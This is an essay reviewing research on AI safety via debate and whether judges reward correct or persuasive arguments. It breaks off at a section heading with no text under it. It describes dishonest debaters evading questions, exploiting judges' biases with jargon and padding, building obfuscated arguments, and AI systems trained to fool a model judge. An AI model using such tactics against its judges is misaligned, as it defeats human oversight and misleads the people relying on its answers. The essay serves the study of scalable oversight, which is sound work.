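# Do judges of debates reward correct arguments or persuasive ones? Evidence from persuasion research, argument-quality research and experiments on AI debate

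## How a debate is judged and what a verdict can reward

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI model, decides which side wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback when the people giving it have limited skill and time.

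The need for AI debate comes from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of the kinds that score highly. People can score tasks they cannot do themselves. Someone who could not steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether it did one. But when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out.

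Debate adds a second system, as capable as the first, that benefits from finding flaws in the first system's argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point where the dispute ends, rather than weigh everything that could bear on the choice.

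A verdict can serve as a training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model propose a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic attack it, then asked a weaker model to judge the debate by casting eight votes. If six votes went to the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Over many rounds, this training makes whatever wins votes more frequent. A verdict can also serve as a check on finished work. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that lets an AI agent write research papers and uses a paper only if several debates all judge it to be true. Neither use has a known answer against which to correct a mistaken verdict, so both depend on judges tending to side with the debater who is right.

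### One question under two protocols

Michael and colleagues ran many of their debates with people as both debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story that the judge had not read. For one story, the question was why a Russian spy named Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. Answer B was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The experimenters assigned the sides at random, and the judge began by giving each answer a 50% probability.

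Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as verbatim. The debater for A quoted the arrest of two Cuban agents, the discovery of a cache of arms, and the Cubans' complaint that a Russian had framed them. The debater for B quoted Pashkov saying at the sale, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge leaned toward B, 70 to 30, mistakenly thinking that A's evidence did not mention arms. After the debater for A corrected this, the judge moved to 60 to 40 in A's favor and asked how exactly Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The debater for A replied that the arrest came after the sale, and produced the decisive passage, which showed that Pashkov had stolen an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car. The debater for B quoted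 more of the sale but did not contest the point. The judge ended the debate at 99% for A.

In a consultancy, the judge hears from only one adviser, the consultant, who argues for one of the two answers. Michael and colleagues gave consultants twice the space per turn, so that a round contained as much argument as a round of debate. On the Pashkov question, the consultant had to defend B and relied on the same remark about disturbances. The judge asked what someone arguing for A would cite. The consultant mentioned the arrest, called it a tough sell, and never brought up the invoice in the stolen car. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose B, the wrong answer, at 60%, and added that some evidence might be hidden. Michael and colleagues selected these transcripts because the contrast is so clear, so they illustrate how the two protocols work but are not evidence of how often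 either succeeds.

In this design the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so comparing debate with consultancy tests it against a worst-case stand-in for RLHF with a model that misleads its raters. Consultancy also resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

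Protocols vary in who picks the sides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei let both debaters choose their answers, which can be the same. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests both assigned sides and "open" versions, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defends the answer it would choose itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer defends its own solution and a critic may agree or disagree, so neither has to argue for a claim it judges false. The choice of protocol affects how debate compares with consultancy, because a consultant who must defend a bad answer is an easy baseline to beat.

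### Correct, cogent and persuasive

The scoring rules in the Pashkov experiment rewarded the judge for accuracy and the debaters for persuasion. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The experimenters could calculate this because they had an answer key. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's own answer, whether or not it was correct and however the debater won the judge over. In the debate above, the debater for A scored about −0.01 and the debater for B about −6.6.

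A verdict can therefore reward three things: correctness, cogency and persuasiveness. An answer is correct if it is true, whatever the merits of the arguments for it. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. It is persuasive to the extent that it changes its audience's views, which here means the judge's probability. The three often coincide, but problems arise when they don't. The transcripts that Michael and colleagues published include an example of each situation.

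When GPT-4 debated both sides of the Pashkov question, the debater for A, the correct answer, made a bad argument. It kept citing the remark about disturbances near the United States as proof that Pashkov wanted scapegoats, but the remark, if anything, supports B. The judge called the exchange circular and ended it at 65% for A.

The human consultant's argument for B looks cogent, even though B is false. Its premises are true. Pashkov did say that he favored disturbances near the United States, and he did sell the arms. Both facts bear directly on his motive, and they seem sufficient to support B if one doesn't know about the invoice.

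A sound argument can fail to convince a judge. In a debate on another story, the question was whether a coldly logical narrator felt anything about killing a man. The debater for the correct answer quoted the narrator's report of a tear running down his cheek. The judge thought this evidence was weak and ended the debate after one round, giving the wrong answer a 70% probability.

The judge's instructions change which of these the verdict is meant to reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest telling the judge to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing", which makes the judge assess the debaters' statements as well as the answer. Michael and colleagues asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. In the mathematics debates of 2026, the judge had to rule on the final answer and disregard the quality of the reasoning. A judge following either of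 the last two instructions may properly vote for the side that argued worse.

### Judge accuracy and chance

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer. With two answers, one of them correct, a judge who flips a coin scores 50% on average, the chance level. A judge who believes every consultant also scores 50% if consultants defend the wrong answer half the time. So in these designs, accuracy above 50% means that the judge has some information about which answer is correct.

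A judge can reach a correct verdict without help from the debate, because what the judge believed before the arguments began may already be right. Michael and colleagues used questions about fiction to rule this out as far as possible, and in 91% of their debates the judge's initial confidence in an answer was between 45% and 55%. Prior beliefs are harder to rule out with questions about the real world. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used scientific and technological discoveries, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. Debate should therefore be credited with only about five percentage points, even though the final accuracy was forty points above chance.

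The chance level also changes when debaters choose their own answers. If a proposer is right 70% of the time, a judge who approves everything will be 70% accurate without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on recognizing correct and incorrect answers, then averages the two scores. The judge who approves everything gets 0.82 for correct answers, zero for incorrect ones and 0.41 overall.

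### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Two judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly as sources of reward. If a judge errs at random on 20% of verdicts, perhaps from tiredness or misreading a line, a true answer still wins 80% of the time, so over many debates a system gets more reward by being right. Taking the majority of nine independent verdicts on the same debate reduces the error rate to about 2%. Buhl and colleagues expect such random errors to average out over training.

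Suppose a judge errs whenever the wrong side uses technical jargon, which happens in 20% of debates. Nine verdicts from this judge, or from nine judges with the same weakness, will agree with one another and still be wrong 20% of the time. The error rate can also rise, because a debater rewarded for winning can learn to use jargon every time. Jargon here is a cue, a feature that sways the judge without bearing on correctness. Judge hacking is winning through such errors instead of by being right.

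*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a case where people correctly answer all but a small fraction of questions drawn from a natural distribution, such as the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters instead choose which sub-questions reach the judge, and they may steer toward strange ones that fall mostly within the fraction people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not guarantee a low error rate on the questions skilled debaters choose.

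### Known answers and weakened judges

Judge accuracy is hard to measure because debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, which leaves no way to check the verdict. If such a source existed, researchers could train a system on it directly. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Most experiments do this, using questions from reading tests, mathematics problems or programs that a computer can test. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues kept the known answers out of debate training and used them only to measure its effect.

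Answer keys also contain mistakes. One reading question asked for the specialties of two doctors in a story. The key listed them as unknown, although they are given in the story as medicine and surgery. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the keys to estimate that even the best possible judging would match the key only about 92.5% of the time.

Experimenters must also make the judge weaker than the debaters, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The simplest way is a hidden-evidence debate, in which only the debaters can see the source that settles the question, as with the Pashkov story. Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The debate is useful only if the judge can still check some of the evidence, which is why the verbatim quotations matter.

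Another way is to use a smaller model as judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had models such as GPT-3.5 judge debates between copies of the stronger Gemini Pro 1.5. A smaller judge is not always weaker at the task, however. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the model in training was at first slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems and overtook it only during training.

A lay reader can judge a dispute between human experts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert didn't notice, and the judge picked the liar.

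Using a smaller model or a lay reader as the judge allows a visible-evidence debate, in which the judge sees the same problem and material as the debaters and lacks only their ability. Debaters can help a judge who cannot see the evidence simply by finding the right passage and showing it, but they must help a judge who already sees everything to reason about it. Success in hidden-evidence debates therefore does not establish success in visible-evidence debates, which are closer to the case of a person supervising a system that thinks better than they do.

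There are three competing views of what verdicts reward under these conditions. The first is that the truth has the advantage when the judge hears both sides, because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The second is that judges reward persuasiveness, so a skilled enough debater can win from either side. The third is that correct answers win reliably only when the dispute comes down to something the judge can check.

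## The view that truth has the advantage when both sides are heard

Irving and colleagues' central claim was that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They offered it as a hypothesis that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth, and nobody has to know the truth beforehand. They hoped that at every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

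### Why one flaw can be enough

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge cannot count that far. The debater must also say how many of the primes lie below 500,000, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. The debater can choose where to put the error, but because the total is wrong, at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong too. The opponent identifies a wrong count, and the debater has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

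The opponent in this example doesn't have to prove the right total, and the judge looks at only one of the million numbers. A liar has to defend whichever statement the opponent attacks, while the opponent only has to find one that is false. In human debating competitions, by contrast, a team loses points for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered.

The same thing can happen in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people see a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel of it. An honest debater might point to a small rectangle and say that its center is the cat's green eye. The liar might reply that the green is a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult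 to lie in informal play.

"AI safety via debate" also reports an experiment that could be scored. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. From six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of the time, and 88.9% if the liar had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it. Much of the advantage therefore came from holding the liar to one answer. The game also favored honesty because neither side could fake a pixel. Even so, the liar found it especially easy to pass off certain digits as others, such as a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, and a trained debater can exploit systematic errors like these in a judge.

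A theorem from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require, shows how much debate could in principle help a judge. Without help, a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the question, can solve the problems in the class P. With one adviser who proposes solutions for the judge to check, the judge can solve those in NP. With two opposing debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains the other two and includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The theorem assumes that the judge performs the final check without error, and Irving and colleagues described it as only an analogy for human judges.

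### What the argument assumes

Spelled out, the argument that lying loses needs five premises, two about the debaters and three about the judge.

1. Debaters: a false answer depends on at least one false step, and an opponent as able as the liar can find it.
2. Debaters: training brings both sides close enough to best play that the opponent does find it and point it out.
3. Judge: once the dispute has narrowed to that step, the judge can see that it is false.
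4. Judge: the judge treats the exposed flaw as decisive, however attractive the rest of the case is.
5. Judge: a judge who believed the false answer at the start can still be argued out of it.

To find the false step, a debater must be about as capable as the liar. Irving and colleagues propose having one model play both sides, which makes them equally capable, but the honest side may still have the harder job. In their original scheme, the honest debater might need to simulate a number of steps that grows exponentially with the problem, more than any real system could manage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps even if the liar uses exponentially many. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they argue for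 what they believe, which may help honest debaters, but only where the models' beliefs are correct.

A debater may reach a false answer without making a false step, by combining many weak pieces of evidence that are each described accurately. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can challenge it if it is too high. They admit that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

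Training could also fail to reach honest play or to stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, no longer meeting lies, forget how to expose them. A debater that went back to lying would then win for a while. Seven years later, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, still wrote that a safety case would have to establish separately that the system has become good at debate and that being good at debate means being mostly honest.

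The 2018 proposal uses a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long to illustrate how a judge could check the last step of a debate. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference about "functors", a concept unfamiliar to the judge. They agree on three statements but dispute a fourth. A judge with basic mathematical training can see that the fourth follows from the other three without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

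They also wanted the judge to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues point out that if lies are easier to refute than truths, this rule means the best debaters never lie, though they dropped the rule in their own experiments. Real judges may not follow it anyway. If a debater makes one moving point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

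One problem for the last premise is belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Irving and colleagues cited several psychological studies of this bias and listed possible remedies, including majority votes, better instructions and training for judges. Defenders of the view can also cite more encouraging psychological research on how people judge arguments.

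### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

In 2011 Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason mainly to argue with one another. On this account, speakers want to convince, so they look for reasons that support their own side and put little effort into testing them. Listeners, however, need to tell good reasons from bad ones, because they will be misled if they accept bad arguments and learn nothing if they reject every argument.

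Mercier and Sperber told ProSocial World (2018) that people produce reasons in a "biased and lazy" way even in groups that succeed. They said these groups succeed because people evaluate other people's reasons more objectively and hold them to a higher standard. Mercier concludes that more debate and more conflict between opinions should give better results, because evaluating reasons then matters more than producing them.

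AI debate fits this theory closely. The protocol is designed for one-sided debaters and leaves evaluation to a judge with no side to defend. If the theory is right, one-sided debaters do little harm as long as they argue opposing sides.

However, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* describes groups as reasoning better when their members disagree but share common incentives. Two AI debaters share no incentive, since one wins only if the other loses. Defenders can answer that the theory already assumes partisan speakers and requires only that the listener want the truth. That may be so, but partisans in a discussion group usually believe what they are defending, and a debater trained to win may not.

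### Arguments against confidence

The best evidence for this theory comes from group problem-solving. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, 10% to 20% of people succeed alone. In one experiment, 70% to 80% succeeded after discussing it in small groups. This may be because whoever has the right answer gives the best argument for it, or because that person sounds the most confident. In the second case, groups would be following confidence, which happens to go with being right.

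In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether groups reason well because of their members' arguments or their members' confidence. In the first test, 42 students in Paris solved three short problems, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (The tempting answer is 10 cents and the right one is 5.) After each problem, the students read another participant's argument, printed on paper and without phrases such as "it's obvious", so that they couldn't tell how confident its writer was. In 18 of 40 cases, students with a wrong answer switched after reading an argument for the right one. In the 35 cases where students with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, nobody switched.

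In a second experiment, 215 people tried a harder puzzle online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. Of the 166 participants who gave that answer, 65 changed their minds after reading the correct argument, and 62 of those could then justify the right answer themselves. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle abandoned the right answer.

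People who were more confident in the wrong answer changed their minds about as often (42%) as those who were less confident (36%). This gives some support to the premise that a judge can be argued out of a false belief, but Trouche and colleagues note that it seems to conflict with many earlier findings on prior beliefs. They suspect that the argument was simple enough to cause sudden insight before people could think up objections.

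One follow-up test bears directly on whether people respond to an argument's cogency or its surface. Trouche and colleagues kept the arguments word for word but changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The answer to this version cannot be determined, so the argument for "yes" is invalid, and only one of 26 people accepted it.

The follow-up most like a debate gave everyone both arguments, one for each answer. Five of the 55 people whose answers counted had solved the puzzle alone, and 21 more switched to the correct answer after reading the two arguments. The share who were correct rose substantially, from 9% to about 47%, but as judges of a two-sided debate these readers would have done no better than chance.

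Proponents can reply that a reader puzzled by a printed argument has nobody to ask. When Trouche and colleagues let 98 Swiss students discuss the puzzle in groups of three to five, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in the analysis that started with at least one correct member adopted the correct answer. Five of them had started with only one correct member, and in four of the 11 the most confident person had been wrong. Trouche and colleagues excluded a group that followed the logic but objected that a widower is neither married nor unmarried. In larger groups, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that a counterintuitive right answer spread when people could argue for it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

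Children did almost as well on two of the three arithmetic problems that Trouche and colleagues gave to 151 French fifth graders. On those two, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member ended up correct. They did worse on the third, about a stamp collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for feels like a loss that cancels the first gain. Only 8 of 13 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer, and confident children who were wrong often prevailed.

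Trouche and colleagues think the children with the right answer could do the sum but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer. If so, the honest side had a proof but not the refutation the group needed. The 2018 claim that lies are easy to refute fails in such a case, although an AI debater might find the explanation that a ten-year-old could not.

The main objection to this evidence is that all the tasks have answers a listener can check once somebody explains them. In his research on groups, Patrick Laughlin makes this a condition for the truth to win. Trouche and colleagues chose such problems to find out whether people *can* follow arguments and disregard confidence when conditions are good. They attribute most failures elsewhere to people lacking the necessary concepts. In one earlier experiment, children discussing a physics problem talked one another into the wrong answer,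 but the problem required distinguishing standard from angular speed, which they had presumably never learned to do. Trouche and colleagues argue that such a result is weak evidence against people's ability to recognize a good argument.

This seems a fair defense of human reasoning, but it is less help to AI debate, where the judge normally lacks the relevant concepts. Proponents then have to rely on the debaters' skill in breaking a dispute into steps that need no special concepts, as in the functor example. They can add that people tend to be too pessimistic about argument. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people in six studies to estimate performance on the Wason task. Most, including specialists, underestimated how much group discussion improves it.

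### True messages against false ones

A liar has few ways to argue for a wrong answer to a logic puzzle. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on persuasion across a wider range of topics, with 4,607 participants. The preprint and the dataset are both called *Truth Wins*.

In the first experiment, people wrote short messages to persuade others of a claim. Fay and colleagues told some writers to use information they believed to be true and others to use information they believed to be false, and left the rest free to choose. In the second, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, wrote messages under the same three instructions. The other two experiments repeated the design with messages meant to attract attention. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten people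 rated each message. The raters also reported their belief in the claim before and after reading, and the change was scored from −100 to 100.

*New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments. In all four, messages meant to be true persuaded readers better than messages meant to be false, which often made readers believe the claim less. Writers who were free to choose mostly stayed close to the truth.

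These results are compatible with *The spread of true and false news online*, which found that false stories on Twitter traveled farther and faster than true ones. That paper measured sharing, which is different from believing, and a judge's verdict is closer to belief. In the experiments by Fay and colleagues, perceived truth best explained persuasion, while positive emotion and social engagement best explained sharing.

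A climate change experiment, reported in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, also supports this view. False statements scored 1.19 points lower than true ones on agreement and 0.93 points lower on persuasiveness. Rhetorical techniques made far less difference and, on average, slightly lowered both scores. But many participants must already have had views about the climate, so some of the gap may reflect prior belief.

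An obvious objection to Fay and colleagues is that their liars were not very good. They were ordinary volunteers told to use false information, with no practice or feedback. Readers responded to how true a message seemed, so a debater that learns from thousands of verdicts would learn to make false claims seem true. The proponents' best reply is that readers found GPT-3.5's messages more persuasive than the human ones, particularly when the model was told to be truthful. In that comparison, greater skill helped the truth more. But GPT-3.5 was following a prompt and had not been trained to deceive.

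When listeners have nothing to check, the advantage nearly disappears. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had 100 students record two 30-second videos each, one describing a real news story and one an invented story. A student could earn $10 by convincing a viewer. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers actually believed 56% and 52%. In a further experiment, 81% of people chose to lie for double pay when they did not have to be convincing, but only 33% did when they had to be, because many believed the truth would be more convincing. A debater in training learns from actual verdicts rather than from such expectations, and on these figures honesty would raise its chance of being believed by four percentage points.

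Irving and colleagues could accept this result without giving up their claim. They wrote that debate is useless for deciding how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The viewers of these videos were in a similar position, and they also had no second speaker to point out what was wrong with a story.

The lack of a second speaker matters even more when a liar uses only true statements. Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, found that falsehoods persuade people no better than a misleading selection of true statements. An advantage for true statements therefore does not guarantee an advantage for true answers. The human consultant in the Pashkov story quoted the text accurately but led the judge to the wrong conclusion by leaving out a passage that an opponent could have supplied.

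Skilled speakers can also convince people of falsehoods when nobody argues against them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a model can do this in a back-and-forth text conversation. Proponents can reply that such a conversation is a consultancy, and that their claim applies only to debates with a capable opponent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that skill may even help the judge when an opponent is present.

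## The view that judges reward persuasiveness

People who expect persuasiveness to win point out that a judge who cannot check an answer has only the debaters' words to go on. They argue that verdicts respond to features of the arguments, such as clarity, detail and confidence, that only sometimes accompany correctness. They also argue that a debater that learns from verdicts will produce more of whatever sways the judge, whether or not it is related to being right.

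On this view, even sensible judges can reward persuasiveness over correctness. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence and crispness without being experts themselves. Someone who understands a subject usually explains it more crisply than someone who is bluffing. But crispness is a reliable cue only while it is hard to fake, and a debater rewarded for crisp explanations will learn to give them for wrong answers as well as right ones.

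In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such cues in debates about detective stories. They had a model rewrite one side's speeches with techniques such as jargon and padding, and kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge. The verdicts of 369 people then moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, which was right about the culprit in half the rewritten debates. Dual-process models of persuasion, which distinguish scrutinizing arguments from relying on cues, would predict that listeners rely on cues most when they are least able to scrutinize the arguments.

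### What practice does for a liar

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell ask whether the *winning* strategy in a debate is honest. This is a harder question than whether honest debaters usually win. If experimenters pick debaters at random, the honest ones may win only because nobody has practiced lying. Experimenters can let debaters practice against one another and keep the ones who win most, but there may still be a better dishonest strategy that none of them has found.

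Using experts as debaters doesn't solve this. Irving and Askell note that experts outside law, politics and philosophy may have no training in building an account that is both consistent and misleading. A physicist, for example, may be an expert only in trying to tell the truth.

Human liars also give themselves away in ways that a trained AI system might not. In the game about the hidden photograph of a cat or dog, the judge could tell each player to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible. The honest player would win, because they can describe the picture while a human liar struggles to invent details that quickly. But that win would be weak evidence about a system that invents as fluently as it describes. Results from the unpracticed liars in the experiments on false messages and invented news stories are also weak evidence about such a system.

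Kenton and colleagues found that AI systems trained against a model judge learn to fool it, though less when they face an opponent. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model on its own judgments of its answers fails for a structural reason: those judgments do not track correctness.

### A model of selection with invented numbers

The harm from selection depends on which side benefits from it. Suppose the judge scores each side and picks the one with the higher score. Each side gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a random style score drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These numbers are invented, and they make a correct answer add as much to the score as one standard deviation of style.

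If each side writes a single draft, the correct side wins unless the other side's style term exceeds its own by more than 1. The difference between two independent style terms has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A lead of 1 is about 0.71 standard deviations (1/1.41), so the correct side wins about 76% of the time.

If only the wrong side writes 16 drafts and submits the most stylish, its style score is the best of 16 draws, which averages about 1.77 with a standard deviation of about 0.54. The correct side, which submits its first draft, then trails by 0.77 on average. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.54²), or about 1.14, so the correct side wins about 25% of the time.

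If both sides pick the best of 16 drafts, each gains 1.77 and the correct side again leads by 1. But two drafts picked this way differ less in style than two first drafts do. The difference now has a standard deviation of √(0.54² + 0.54²), or about 0.77, so the lead is 1.3 standard deviations and the correct side wins about 90% of the time.

The best answer to the selection argument is that debate trains both sides, whereas an adviser in a consultancy can polish a wrong answer while nobody polishes the right one. In the model, when competing speakers are equally polished, correctness decides more of the verdicts than it did before.

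The result depends on the assumption that both sides gain equally from style. If a liar has twice as much to gain, because it is free to tell whichever story sounds best, its style term has a standard deviation of 2. The correct side then still wins about 67% of the time with one draft each, but only a little over a quarter of the time with 16 drafts each. An experiment with unpracticed debaters would therefore find an advantage for the correct side that training would reverse.

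The assumption that draft quality follows a bell curve also matters, though less. If brilliant drafts were more common than a bell curve implies, selecting among drafts on both sides could slightly lower the correct side's share instead of raising it.

Nobody knows in general whether honest or dishonest debaters gain more from skill. Honest debaters may gain more because they can use their skill to expose lies, and GPT-3.5's greater skill at writing messages helped the truth most. The strongest evidence that dishonest debaters gain more comes from debates in which liars found a technique that the honest debaters could not answer.

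### Arguments too long to check

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics puzzles that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges found it confusing. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In early trials, the debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

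The dishonest debaters gained an advantage mainly by being evasive. In one exchange about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice froze unevenly. The opponent pretended not to understand what varying density meant and asked a question of its own. Other dishonest debaters divided a problem incorrectly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Some used an ambiguous phrase and decided later what it meant.

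The team changed the rules to stop each trick. Debaters had to narrow the dispute to one claim at a time. They could also cross-examine a copy of their opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy would not know how the debate had developed since, so it could not adjust its meaning to fit later arguments. People cannot be copied, so the researchers used approximations, such as having debaters work in pairs.

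One trick survived, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated argument in *Debate update* (2020). It is a long argument for a false conclusion, and neither debater knows which few of its steps are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, so there must be a flaw, but cannot point to it.

To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts it, argues that the answer follows, and then repeats the process to support the sub-claim. After many repetitions, a debater with a false answer has many plausible falsehoods to build on, and doesn't need to know which of its claims are false.

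Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. The question is whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater uses a standard test, which shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The liar picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater therefore can't find the half that contains the error, as it always could in the example about counting primes below one million, and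 splitting the range further doesn't help.

Distrusting all such arguments would not work, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest critic can then claim that it has a flaw somewhere and admit to not knowing where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

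Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. Failing to find an error in the proof of the test is good evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor shows very little. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

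They illustrate the strategy with outlines of arguments and do not report how often it won. They also say it is less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater already has plenty of ways to confuse matters. The reports therefore establish that the strategy exists, but not that it usually succeeds. Even so, it undermines the argument that one flaw is enough to expose a lie, because that argument assumes the opponent can find the flaw. The strategy works even against an unbiased judge, and it rewards a skill that only the side with the weaker case needs.

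The problem arises partly because experts rely on intuition. A physicist may be right to be 90% confident in an answer because of intuitions built up over many similar problems. An argument that broke those intuitions into steps a layperson could check might be so long that the physicist could not find an error in it either. The theorem that a judge can settle any question in PSPACE avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust essentially only what a debater could verify with its own resources.

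### The prover-estimator reply

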